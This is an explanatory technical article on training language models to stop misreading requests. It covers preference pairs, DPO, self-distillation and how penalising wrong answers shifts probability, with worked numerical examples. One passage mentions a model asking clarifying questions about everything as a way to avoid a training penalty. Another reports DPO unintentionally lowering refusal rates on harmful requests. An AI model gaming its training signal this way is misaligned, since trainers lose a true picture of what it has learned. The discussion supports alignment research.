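# Training language models on their own misreadings of what people want

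## Misreadings and how they become training data

Language models sometimes carry out a different request from the one a person meant. Someone who types "Can you look over my cover letter?" may want a rewrite, corrections to the spelling and grammar only, or just an opinion on whether the letter is good enough to send. The words fit all three, so the model has to choose one unless it asks. Several training methods collect the responses in which the model chose wrongly and use them as examples of what not to do. This training may make the model better at working out what people want, or it may only make the penalised answers rarer, and it takes some care to tell which has happened.

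A model's *reading* of a request is the task it thinks the person is asking for, and a *misreading* is a reading that differs from what the person meant. If someone wants an opinion on a letter and the model rewrites it, the model has misread the request, however good the new letter is. If the person wanted corrections and the model tried to make them but missed the misspelt company name, that is an *execution error*, a mistake in carrying out a task that the model read correctly. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, illustrate the difference with the question "Who designed this building?" A model that replies with a profession has misread the question, which calls for a name, whereas naming the wrong person is an execution error. More practice at proofreading will not help a model that proofreads when the person wanted an opinion.

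*PILAPS* (2026), a multiple-choice test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, groups wrong choices into four types: literal readings, non-literal readings that miss the intended meaning, answers that pick up something from the scene but miss the point, and answers unrelated to what the speaker wanted. "Yes, I can" would be a literal reading of the cover-letter request, and a rewrite for someone who wanted an opinion would be a non-literal reading that misses the intended meaning. Literal readings were the most common error for all eight models in both languages on the test's constructed items, and for fifteen of the sixteen model-language pairs on its longer dialogues. But not every task offered every type of wrong answer, so the proportions depend partly on which options were available.

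### From what a person means to what a model does

Yang and colleagues describe the path as a chain with four links:

intended task → message → inferred task → action

They wrote it for one model instructing another, but it applies just as well to a person typing instructions to a model. An error can occur at each arrow.

People often leave part of what they want out of their messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports from real chats that users' own instructions can be imperfect. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how conversational agents recover from errors, defines two ways a message can go wrong. In an ambiguous reference, the user writes "this" or "those" and the conversation doesn't make clear what the word refers to. In an ambiguous interpretation, the query as a whole has several reasonable readings, as the cover-letter request does. If neither the message nor the surrounding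 conversation contains any evidence of the intention, no training can recover it, and the best a model can do is ask.

The misreading itself happens at the second arrow, between the message and the inferred task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital system in which one model sends another the instruction "prioritise urgent cases". One receiving model may interpret "urgent" as meaning severe symptoms, while another may interpret it as meaning little time left.

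At the last step, a model can interpret the request correctly but carry it out wrongly. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has some clear examples, because its models state their interpretation before they answer. Sometimes a model stated a valid interpretation and then gave facts about a different person from the one the interpretation implied. On database questions, a model sometimes wrote a query that did not match its own interpretation, for instance by adding ID fields that the question never mentioned. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) reports something similar for agents that use software tools. Their most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order, which suggests that the models generally understood what actions the user wanted. A language model classified these failures, so the breakdown is somewhat uncertain.

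A wrong reading can also end in an acceptable response. Suppose the person wanted corrections and the model set out to rewrite the letter, but the letter was already so good that the model changed only two typos. Yang and colleagues measured a model's choice of task and its answer in separate calls, and found wrong task choices alongside correct answers in all six of their question sets. A training method that judges only the response will treat such a case as a good example, including the misreading. It will also treat a poorly executed opinion as a bad example even when the person wanted an opinion, which pushes the model away from a response based on the right reading.

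### What training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

P(response | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. The system usually produces a response by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A model can therefore respond to the same cover-letter request in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that in a hundred samples it rewrites the letter sixty times, corrects it thirty times and gives an opinion ten times. If the person wanted an opinion, ninety of those responses are misreadings.

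Training shifts these shares. They add up to 100 per cent, so if the share of rewrites falls, other shares must rise. If the increase is in corrections, this person is no better off.

*Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model requests with good responses and raises the probability of each token in those responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, which are scored, often by a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The update then makes high-scoring responses more likely and, in the usual versions, makes below-average ones less likely. A *preference pair* is two responses to one request, one marked better and one marked worse, for example an opinion on the letter and a rewrite of it. The pair contains no information about corrections. A *negative example* is any output that training makes less likely, or discards,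 because someone or something judged it wrong.

The source of the examples also matters. *On-policy* data are sampled from the current state of the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to pick its actions). *Off-policy* data come from another model, from people, or from an earlier state of the same model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people working on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything sampled from the version of the model they started with. The strict sense is more useful for misreadings because they change during training. After a round that penalises rewriting, the model's most common mistake with the cover letter may be correcting it, and pairs from before that round will contain few corrections.

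Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether preference data includes responses from the model being trained. Lambert recounts that work around Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, found that it should include some. A year later, two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs whose better response came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and whose worse response came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. That may well hold for general quality, but it seems less convincing for misreadings, because a very small model's bad responses show how that model goes wrong, and a larger model is unlikely to go wrong on the same requests in the same way.

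### The training cycle

Most of the methods follow the same cycle. The model produces one or more responses to a request. Someone or something detects that a response did the wrong task and labels it as bad, or as worse than another. Training on these labels changes the model's probabilities, and the updated model produces the next batch. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe almost this loop in *The Cringe Loss*. They trained a model on good and bad examples and let it generate new responses. A classifier trained on the original examples labelled these responses, and they trained again on the enlarged set. Two rounds were enough for a significant improvement.

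The methods differ mainly in who does the detecting:

- Under *self-critique*, the model itself looks for faults in its own response and often writes a better version.
- Under *rejection sampling*, a reward model or some other checker scores several responses to each request (ten to thirty or more, in the successful cases Lambert describes), and training uses only the ones it keeps.
- With on-policy preference data, a person, a reward model or a judging language model compares fresh responses from the current model and marks one as worse than another.
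- With users' corrections, the person who made the request detects the error and points it out in the next message.

A detector of misreadings also has to interpret the request, and it can get it wrong. If a model takes "look over" to mean "rewrite" and is then asked to criticise its response, it may well check the quality of the rewrite and find nothing wrong. A separate judge may not make that particular mistake, but it still has to guess what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted but usually don't say. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and classed about 82 per cent as neutral and 17 per cent as negative feedback. Some of the negative feedback was unjustified, as when a user complained about a correct refusal.

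Training methods also differ in what they do with a bad response once it is detected. Rejection sampling discards it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods of this kind as having no "negative gradient", meaning that they never directly lower the probability of a response. The bad response becomes rarer only because other responses become more common. Training on preference pairs lowers its probability directly, as do the usual forms of reinforcement learning.

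Users' corrections need processing before a model can train on them, because a complaint is neither a score nor a better response. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use *self-distillation*, which trains a model to answer as it would if it had extra information. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user writes back "I said YES or NO only." The method adds this complaint to the prompt as a hint and compares the probability the model gives each token of its original reply with and without the hint. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the hint makes less likely, here the superfluous words after "YES", and raises the probability of tokens that it makes more likely. Nobody has to label the data, but the method depends on the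 model understanding the complaint, and "no, I just wanted to know what you think" is a harder hint to use than a reminder about format.

### From repeated words to misread requests

Lowering a model's score for its own bad output predates chatbots. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, trace the idea to the structured perceptron, a learning algorithm from 2002. They wanted to reduce repetition. When their baseline model always picked the most probable next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 per cent in human text. *Unlikelihood training* adds a term to the usual objective that lowers the probability of chosen tokens, such as words that have already appeared. A second version took its negative examples from the model's own output, by having the model write a continuation and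 penalising the repeats in it. Finding these repeats takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require knowing what anyone meant.

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, but it may promote other undesirable ones. Adolphs and colleagues, citing this concern from earlier work, proposed the CRINGE loss, which compares each token of a bad response with an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions and trains the model to rank the alternative higher. They list failure to address the user's intent among the problems that larger models and more ordinary data had not solved, but their experiments dealt with toxic replies, contradictions and open-ended dialogue. The method is also limited because the alternative token comes from the same model that made the mistake. When a user wants an opinion on a letter and the model starts rewriting it, the model's other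 top predictions may also belong to a rewrite, in which case the comparison will not lead it to an opinion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate good and bad examples with preference pairs. DPO widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse response of a pair, relative to a frozen *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In its original form, the pairs come from the reference model at the start and the dataset then stays fixed, so the data are on-policy at the first step and drift off-policy after that.

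Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) soon brought back the loop in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They adapted CRINGE to pairs and ran DPO in rounds, which they called Iterative DPO. After the first round, the model wrote four new responses to each of 20,000 instructions, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst responses to each instruction formed a new pair. On a benchmark of 805 instructions, where a language model judged the responses against those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 50.2 per cent after one round of DPO to 53.6 after two. Pairwise CRINGE rose from 52.0 to 54.7. These gains in general preference are modest, and they don't show how many of the improved responses reflected a better reading of the instruction.

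Tajwar and colleagues then studied when it helps to train on fresh samples and to directly lower the probability of bad responses. Both methods helped most when the starting model seldom produced the best responses. When good responses were already likely, plain supervised training on existing data could do well enough. A model that hardly ever gives an opinion when asked to "look over" something would fall under the first, harder case.

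On-policy methods have since spread. Lambert describes versions of DPO that generate new responses throughout training, and treats on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own output token by token, as a core method. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used a form of self-distillation for its Composer 2.5 model. A judging model looks for common errors in the model's work and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model is then trained to respond without the hint as it would with it. The hint's content makes a large difference. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat a plain right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, and beat showing the reference solution by 5.27. They attribute this to the critique changing only the tokens where the reasoning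 fails. A misreading may well have no such tokens, because every sentence in a rewrite of the cover letter can be flawless even when the person wanted something else.

### What the training may have achieved

Suppose training has penalised unwanted rewrites of cover letters, and such rewrites have become rare. At least four different changes could explain this.

After training, the model may infer intent better and take "look over" as a request for an opinion when the context suggests it. It may have inferred the intent correctly before but rewritten the text out of habit, and only now act on what it inferred. It may now respond with a clarifying question, such as "Do you want comments, or should I edit it?" Or it may only avoid the penalised outputs and interpret requests as badly as before.

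Unwanted rewrites become less frequent in all four cases, so counting them doesn't show which case occurred. Researchers can distinguish the cases by testing, before and after training, whether the model identifies the intended task when asked what the request calls for, and how it responds to requests in new wordings and situations.

| Change | Picks out the intended task when asked | Response to new wordings and situations |
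|---|---|---|
| Infers the intent better | More often than before | Does the intended task more often |
| Acts on an intent it already inferred | About as often as before, and that was often | Does the intended task more often |
| Asks instead of guessing | May not change | Asks where the request is open, answers where it is clear |
| Only avoids the penalised outputs | About as often as before | The old misreading comes back, or another takes its place |

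The first two changes are *repair*, meaning that the model infers the intended request and acts on it, even in new wordings and situations. The last is *suppression*, which makes particular wrong outputs rarer but leaves the tendency to misread. Asking for clarification is harder to classify. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes models that guessed with high confidence when a quick question would have helped, and others that questioned a reliable partner whose meaning they could have worked out. More questions after training are therefore a good sign only if the model asks them when the context doesn't settle what the user wants, since asking about everything is another way to avoid the penalty.

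A weakness of the question about the task, as Yang and colleagues note, is that showing a model a list of possible tasks may change how it reads the message. Its choice from the list may therefore not match the reading it would have acted on.

Keeping the request the same while changing the circumstances avoids part of this problem, since it needs no list. One person writes "Can you look over my speech? I'm on in five minutes", and another writes "Can you look over my speech? I hate how it sounds, change whatever you like." A model that has become better at inferring intent should leave the first speech largely alone and rework the second. A model that has only learned to avoid rewrites will give both people an opinion, and the second person now gets the wrong response because of the training.

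## The mathematics of pushing down a wrong answer

When training makes unwanted rewrites of cover letters less likely, the update formulas go a long way towards predicting which other responses gain. All of them act on *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes for every token in its vocabulary. A function called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u

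Dividing by S means that raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that falls as the model does better on the training data. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Below, x is a request, y is a response, and P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

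### Four updates

Rejection sampling ends in ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The loss is

L = −log P(y | x), averaged over the accepted responses y

At each position, training on an accepted response raises the logit of the accepted token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the logit of every other token v in proportion to p(v). Rejected responses become rarer only because accepted ones become more likely, and the same happens to good responses that weren't sampled. If the checker accepts an opinion that begins "This is strong", an equally good but unsampled opinion that begins "I'd send it" becomes slightly less likely.

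The second update penalises sampled errors directly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning on maths problems into a part that rewards correct responses and a part that penalises wrong ones. The second part has the loss

L = sum of P(y | x) over all wrong responses y

which is simply the total probability of answering wrongly. (On their maths problems, this part alone did surprisingly well.) Nobody can list every wrong response, so in practice the model samples some and training lowers the probability of those. Common errors turn up more often in the samples, so training pushes them down more often.

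The third is DPO. With y⁺ for the better response of a pair, y⁻ for the worse one and P_ref for the reference model's probabilities, its loss depends on a margin m:

m = β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))]

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

gradient of L = −β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log P(y⁺ | x) − gradient of log P(y⁻ | x)]

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the better response up and that of the worse one down. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once m reaches 3, the weight is below 0.05 and the pair has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

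Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model, with the constant β controlling how far the model may drift. The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response that is rare in the reference model therefore needs more reward to become as likely as a common one. Suppose the reference gives rewrites a probability of 0.60, corrections 0.20 and opinions 0.01, and β is 0.1. A correction needs a reward advantage of about 0.11 to become as likely as a rewrite, and an opinion needs about 0.41. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

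Self-distillation, the fourth update, compares the model with itself. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed the version described here for tasks such as programming, where the extra context c might be an error message. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the user's next message instead. The loss is a sum over the positions t in the model's response:

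L = sum over t of KL( P(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ P(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ means the part of the response before position t. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)) over all tokens v, and it is zero when p and q are the same. The model without the context is the "student", and the same model with the context is the "teacher". Putting the student first, as here, is called *reverse* KL. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed within each step. Hübotter and colleagues point out that the teacher could otherwise drift towards the student and ignore the feedback.

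The learning signal for each token is the logarithm of its probability with the context divided by its probability without it:

A(t) = log P(y₍t₎ | x, c, y₍<t₎) − log P(y₍t₎ | x, y₍<t₎)

The *token-level advantage* is the log of a token's probability once the model has seen the complaint divided by its probability in the original response. If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. Common reinforcement learning methods give every token in a response the same advantage, the response's reward minus the average reward of other attempts. The self-distillation signal can be much more local. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a Python function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n", the model included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The advantages were close to zero along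 most of the code and negative where the mistake was, although the feedback contained no corrected program.

"Advantage" is a slightly generous name for the log-ratio. In reinforcement learning, a token's advantage is how much more reward is expected after choosing it than from the model's average choice, and the log-ratio contains no reward. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) shows that following the log-ratio can raise or lower the average reward, depending on whether the teacher's choices are better. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the log-ratio for a whole response matches the user's hidden reward on average, up to a normalising term. But their proof assumes that users choose their next message according to that reward and that the model updates on that message as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, and they describe both assumptions as idealised.

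### Where the lost probability goes

The effect of a penalty on the other responses follows from the softmax formula. Suppose training penalises a sampled token y, so the loss is its probability p(y) = exp(z(y)) / S. Differentiating with respect to y's own logit gives

exp(z(y))/S − (exp(z(y))/S)² = p(y) × (1 − p(y))

and with respect to the logit of any other token v it gives

−exp(z(y)) × exp(z(v)) / S² = −p(y) × p(v)

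Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 1, the sampled token's logit falls by p(y)(1 − p(y)), and the logit of every other token v rises by p(y) × p(v). The rises add up to the fall, and they are largest for the tokens that were already likely.

Zhu and colleagues see three benefits in this rule. The penalty does little damage to grammar and other basic knowledge, because it barely lowers the logit of a nearly certain token, even in a wrong response (by about 0.01 at p = 0.99, against 0.25 at p = 0.5). It also stops by itself once the model no longer makes the mistake. The freed probability goes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, which in maths often include the correct answer.

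The last of these is less reassuring for misreadings, because a model's most plausible alternative to one misreading is often the same misreading in different words. Suppose someone who wants an opinion asks, "Can you look over my cover letter?", and for simplicity that the model has only four possible responses, each a single token. Two of them misread the request as asking for a rewrite. "Here's a rewritten version…" has a probability of 0.40, and "I've redone your letter…" has 0.30. A correction has 0.20 and an opinion 0.10.

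If we penalise only the first wording, its logit falls by 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The other logits rise by 0.40 times their own probabilities, which is 0.12 for the second wording, 0.08 for the correction and 0.04 for the opinion. After softmax, the first wording's probability drops to 0.323, while the second's rises by 0.047 to 0.347, making it the most likely response. The correction gains 0.023 and the opinion gains 0.007.

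Next, penalise both wordings in proportion to how often the model samples them. The changes are the sum of two penalties. The first wording loses 0.24 for its own errors and gets back 0.12 from the penalty on the second, a net fall of 0.12. The second wording falls by 0.09, while the correction rises by 0.14 and the opinion by 0.07. Repeating either procedure widens the difference between them, as the last two rows show:

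| | Rewrite, first wording | Rewrite, second wording | Correction | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| One step, penalising the first wording only | 0.323 | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.107 |
| One step, penalising both as sampled | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.238 | 0.111 |
| Five steps, penalising the first wording only | 0.147 | 0.478 | 0.263 | 0.112 |
| Five steps, penalising both as sampled | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.464 | 0.144 |

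If the training data contain only the first wording, five steps cut that wording's probability by almost two thirds, but the combined probability of the two kinds of rewrite falls only from 0.70 to about 0.63. Counting only the first wording would therefore overstate the improvement. With fresh samples at every step, the combined probability falls to 0.39, because when the model moves to a new wording of an old misreading, that wording can appear in the next batch and be penalised too. This requires a detector that recognises the second wording as the same mistake, and enough samples to include it. A misreading that occurs once in a hundred responses will be missing from a batch of eight more than nine times out of ten.

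Resampling does much less for the opinion, which is what the person wanted. After five steps with fresh samples, the opinion's probability has only reached 0.144, while that of corrections has more than doubled. Penalising corrections as well would prevent that increase, but it wouldn't make opinions rise quickly. Because the probabilities add up to 1, penalising everything except the opinion has the same effect as rewarding the opinion, and raises its logit by p(1 − p). At p = 0.10 that is 0.09, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, so an intended reading with little prior probability gains little from each step. Small gains compound, so many rounds may still make the intended reading likely, but a handful of penalties will mostly raise the probability of the runner-up.

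A rare response can even lose probability when training penalises one of its rivals. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the "squeezing effect". Ren proves for a simplified model that the penalised output loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs gains it. Among the rest, likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, especially when the model was already confident. Suppose rewrites have a probability of 0.85, corrections 0.10 and opinions 0.05, and the sampled error is a correction. One step of the penalty above lowers corrections to 0.086 and opinions to 0.047, and raises rewrites, which are also a misreading, to 0.867.

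The effect is stronger when the penalty applies to the logarithm of the probability, as it does in the half of DPO that lowers the worse response. The factor p(y) then disappears, so the penalised token's logit falls by 1 − p(y) and the logit of every other token v rises by p(v), even if the current model would almost never produce the penalised response. With the same numbers and step size, a log penalty on the correction alone would cut opinions from 0.05 to 0.025. On-policy training restores the missing factor on average, because rare errors are rarely sampled and so rarely penalised. But old data can contain any number of responses that the model no longer gives, and a log penalty applies to them at almost full strength.

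Self-distillation also weights its changes by the model's current probabilities, but the teacher influences where the probability goes. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) derives the gradient at the logits: a token rises if its log-ratio is above the average log-ratio, with the student's probabilities as weights, and falls if it is below. Written out, the change for token v with a step size of 1 is

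p(v) × (A(v) − average of A)

Suppose the student gives rewrites a probability of 0.70, corrections 0.20 and opinions 0.10. The teacher, which is the same model after seeing "no, I just wanted to know what you think", gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The average log-ratio is about −1.17. Rewrites fall by 0.54, corrections rise by 0.23 and opinions rise by 0.31. Opinions now rise more than corrections, whereas the plain penalty on rewrites would have raised corrections by 0.14 and opinions by only 0.07. Corrections still rise, even though the teacher and student give them the same probability, because their log-ratio of 0 is above the average. With further steps, the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

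These are averages over everything the model might have said. Many implementations use only the tokens the model sampled. *Muted Distillation* (2026) does so because the calculation over the full vocabulary doesn't fit in memory. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two versions agree on average, but they can differ a lot in any one case. If the model sampled a rewrite, the update reflects only that rewrites became less likely after the complaint, not that opinions became more likely. In the example, that one sample raises corrections twice as much as opinions. The preference for opinions enters the update only when the model samples an opinion, which is one time in ten here. Hübotter and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the student's top 100 or so tokens at each position.

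*Muted Distillation* also describes reverse KL as *mode-seeking*. It penalizes the student for giving probability to responses that are unlikely under the teacher, but only slightly for neglecting some of the responses that are likely. If the teacher, which sees the complaint, would sometimes give an opinion and sometimes ask what kind of feedback the person wants, a student that cannot match both behaviors may learn only one.

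The one-step calculations predict the effect of a single penalty better than the combined effect of thousands over a full training run. Zhu and colleagues argue that the refinements in standard reinforcement learning methods, such as limits on the size of each update, leave the direction of the push unchanged. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured whether updates during training pointed towards the model's final behaviour, and found that the answer depended on the method. In DPO, the updates that make bad responses less likely did help shape the result, mostly late in training. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, they showed no stable direction and mainly offset the updates that make good responses more likely.

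### Wordings do not move independently

The table treats the four responses as if training could adjust each logit separately. A real network computes all of them from the same parameters, so a change made for one response affects others, including responses to other requests. Ren and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) both write the effect of one small training step on a different request x′ as a product:

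change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −(step size) × A × K × G

G is the gradient at the logits for the training example, which is the push calculated above. K measures how similarly the network treats the two requests, meaning how much a parameter change that alters its output for one also alters its output for the other. A, which is not the advantage here, adjusts for probabilities adding up to 1. If K is close to zero, the training step barely changes the output for the second request. If K is large, the push carries over almost unchanged. A response consists of many tokens, so the full version sums these terms over token positions.

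Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed this directly in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* by taking one DPO step on a single preference pair. The better response became more likely, the worse one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the better one also became noticeably more likely. Ren found an undesirable case in supervised fine-tuning, where the model gave more and more probability to the correct answer to one question as a response to a different question. He suggests this may contribute to one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from a context where it was right.

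Sharing partly helps in the cover letter example. A network probably represents "Here's a rewritten version…" and "I've redone your letter…" in similar ways, so penalising one should lower the other too, which would make the second row of the table too pessimistic. If K is large between all requests that the model misreads in the same way, a penalty on a few of them could even change the reading in general. But K depends on how similarly the network represents things, which need not match how similar they are in meaning to people. An opinion that quotes several sentences of the letter and suggests better ones has a lot in common with a rewrite, so a penalty on rewrites may lower it as well.

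### When the preferred response falls too

DPO rewards a model only for making the better of two responses more probable relative to the worse one. Suppose training halves the probability of the better response, from 0.10 to 0.05, and cuts the worse one to a tenth, from 0.60 to 0.06. The ratio of better to worse rises fivefold and the loss falls, yet the model now gives the better response half as often. The pair's combined probability has dropped from 0.70 to 0.11, and the missing 0.59 has gone to responses outside the pair.

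Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement*. Several groups had already seen preferred responses lose probability during DPO and had attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by running DPO on a single request, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They used three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on the preferred token before DPO. The preferred token lost probability in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96.

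Sometimes the preferred token lost probability to a harmless alternative, as when probability moved from "Yes" to "yes". But when the two tokens in the pair were close in meaning, the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo-1B, the smallest model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised that of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

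None of this could happen if the logits were independent. When the two responses are single tokens, the DPO gradient terms for all other tokens cancel, so an update would raise the better token's logit, lower the worse one's by the same amount, and leave the rest unchanged. The better token's probability would have to rise. The displacement comes from shared parameters. A network computes each logit as the dot product of an internal vector, which represents the text so far, and a fixed-length vector for the token. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the better token's vector minus the worse one's, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

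An invented example with two dimensions shows how "Yes" can benefit. Let the first number stand for how negative a word is and the second for how emphatic:

- "No" is (1, 0)
- "Never" is (1.5, 1)
- "Yes" is (−1, 0)

"No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), a step towards less emphasis but also less negativity. Moving the internal vector by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions and training changes them too, but Razin and colleagues identify the same cause in their theory: the more the two tokens' vectors have in common, the more the preferred token tends to fall.

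In their larger experiment, they tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench test set. A judging model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs instead reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

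This happened because the models refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and pushing the two apart moved probability from refusing to complying. The pairs were fresh samples from the model itself, so using a model's own outputs does not prevent the problem. It may even make the problem more common, because two samples from one model tend to be alike.

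Preference pairs about misreadings can easily have the same defect. If the model gives an opinion 10 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one opinion. In most of the others, both responses are rewrites or corrections. If a judge picks the better-written of two rewrites, the pair records a difference in execution, and training on it with DPO may move probability in a direction nobody intended.

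To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* or CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the network's internal vectors over all positions of the better response, and H⁻ the same for the worse response. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that the network represents the two responses in much the same way. To test it, they sorted a general preference dataset by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more its preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest groups they rose. Counting how many edits separate the two texts, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the effect.

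The remedy was to discard the similar pairs. Longer responses can distort the similarity score, so the experiment used a length-corrected score and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs that scored lowest. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 per cent, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the data is a serious drawback, though the remaining pairs are mostly the informative ones, with one refusal and one non-refusal. For misreadings, the equivalent is to pair responses that do different tasks.

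Later remedies mostly change the loss and keep the data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's term by a number slightly below 1, so that training pushes that response down less hard. This raises the probability of preferred responses but narrows the gap between preferred and rejected ones, and they show theoretically that the two effects occur together. They also note that some pairs are poor. In one example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the preferred and rejected responses are both "Female."

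*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL-based penalty behind DPO with a different measure of distance from the reference model. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to summarise posts, 99.99 per cent of the preferred responses that had lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in the second, compared with 10.91 per cent under the new loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability falls sharply, lowering the probability of the whole response. It reduces the displacement with an extra term aimed at such tokens.

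Displacement matters less when there are many good responses. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where the probability may move to another acceptable response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. Requests that a model misreads are probably closer to maths. There are many ways to phrase an opinion on a letter, but if the model rarely gave opinions to begin with, most of the responses the probability can move to are misreadings. The remedies keep the preferred response's probability from falling, which doesn't help if that response was itself a misreading.

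### Different readings with the same loss

Even if the pairs are good, the samples are fresh and the preferred responses become more probable, the loss may still not determine how the model interprets requests.

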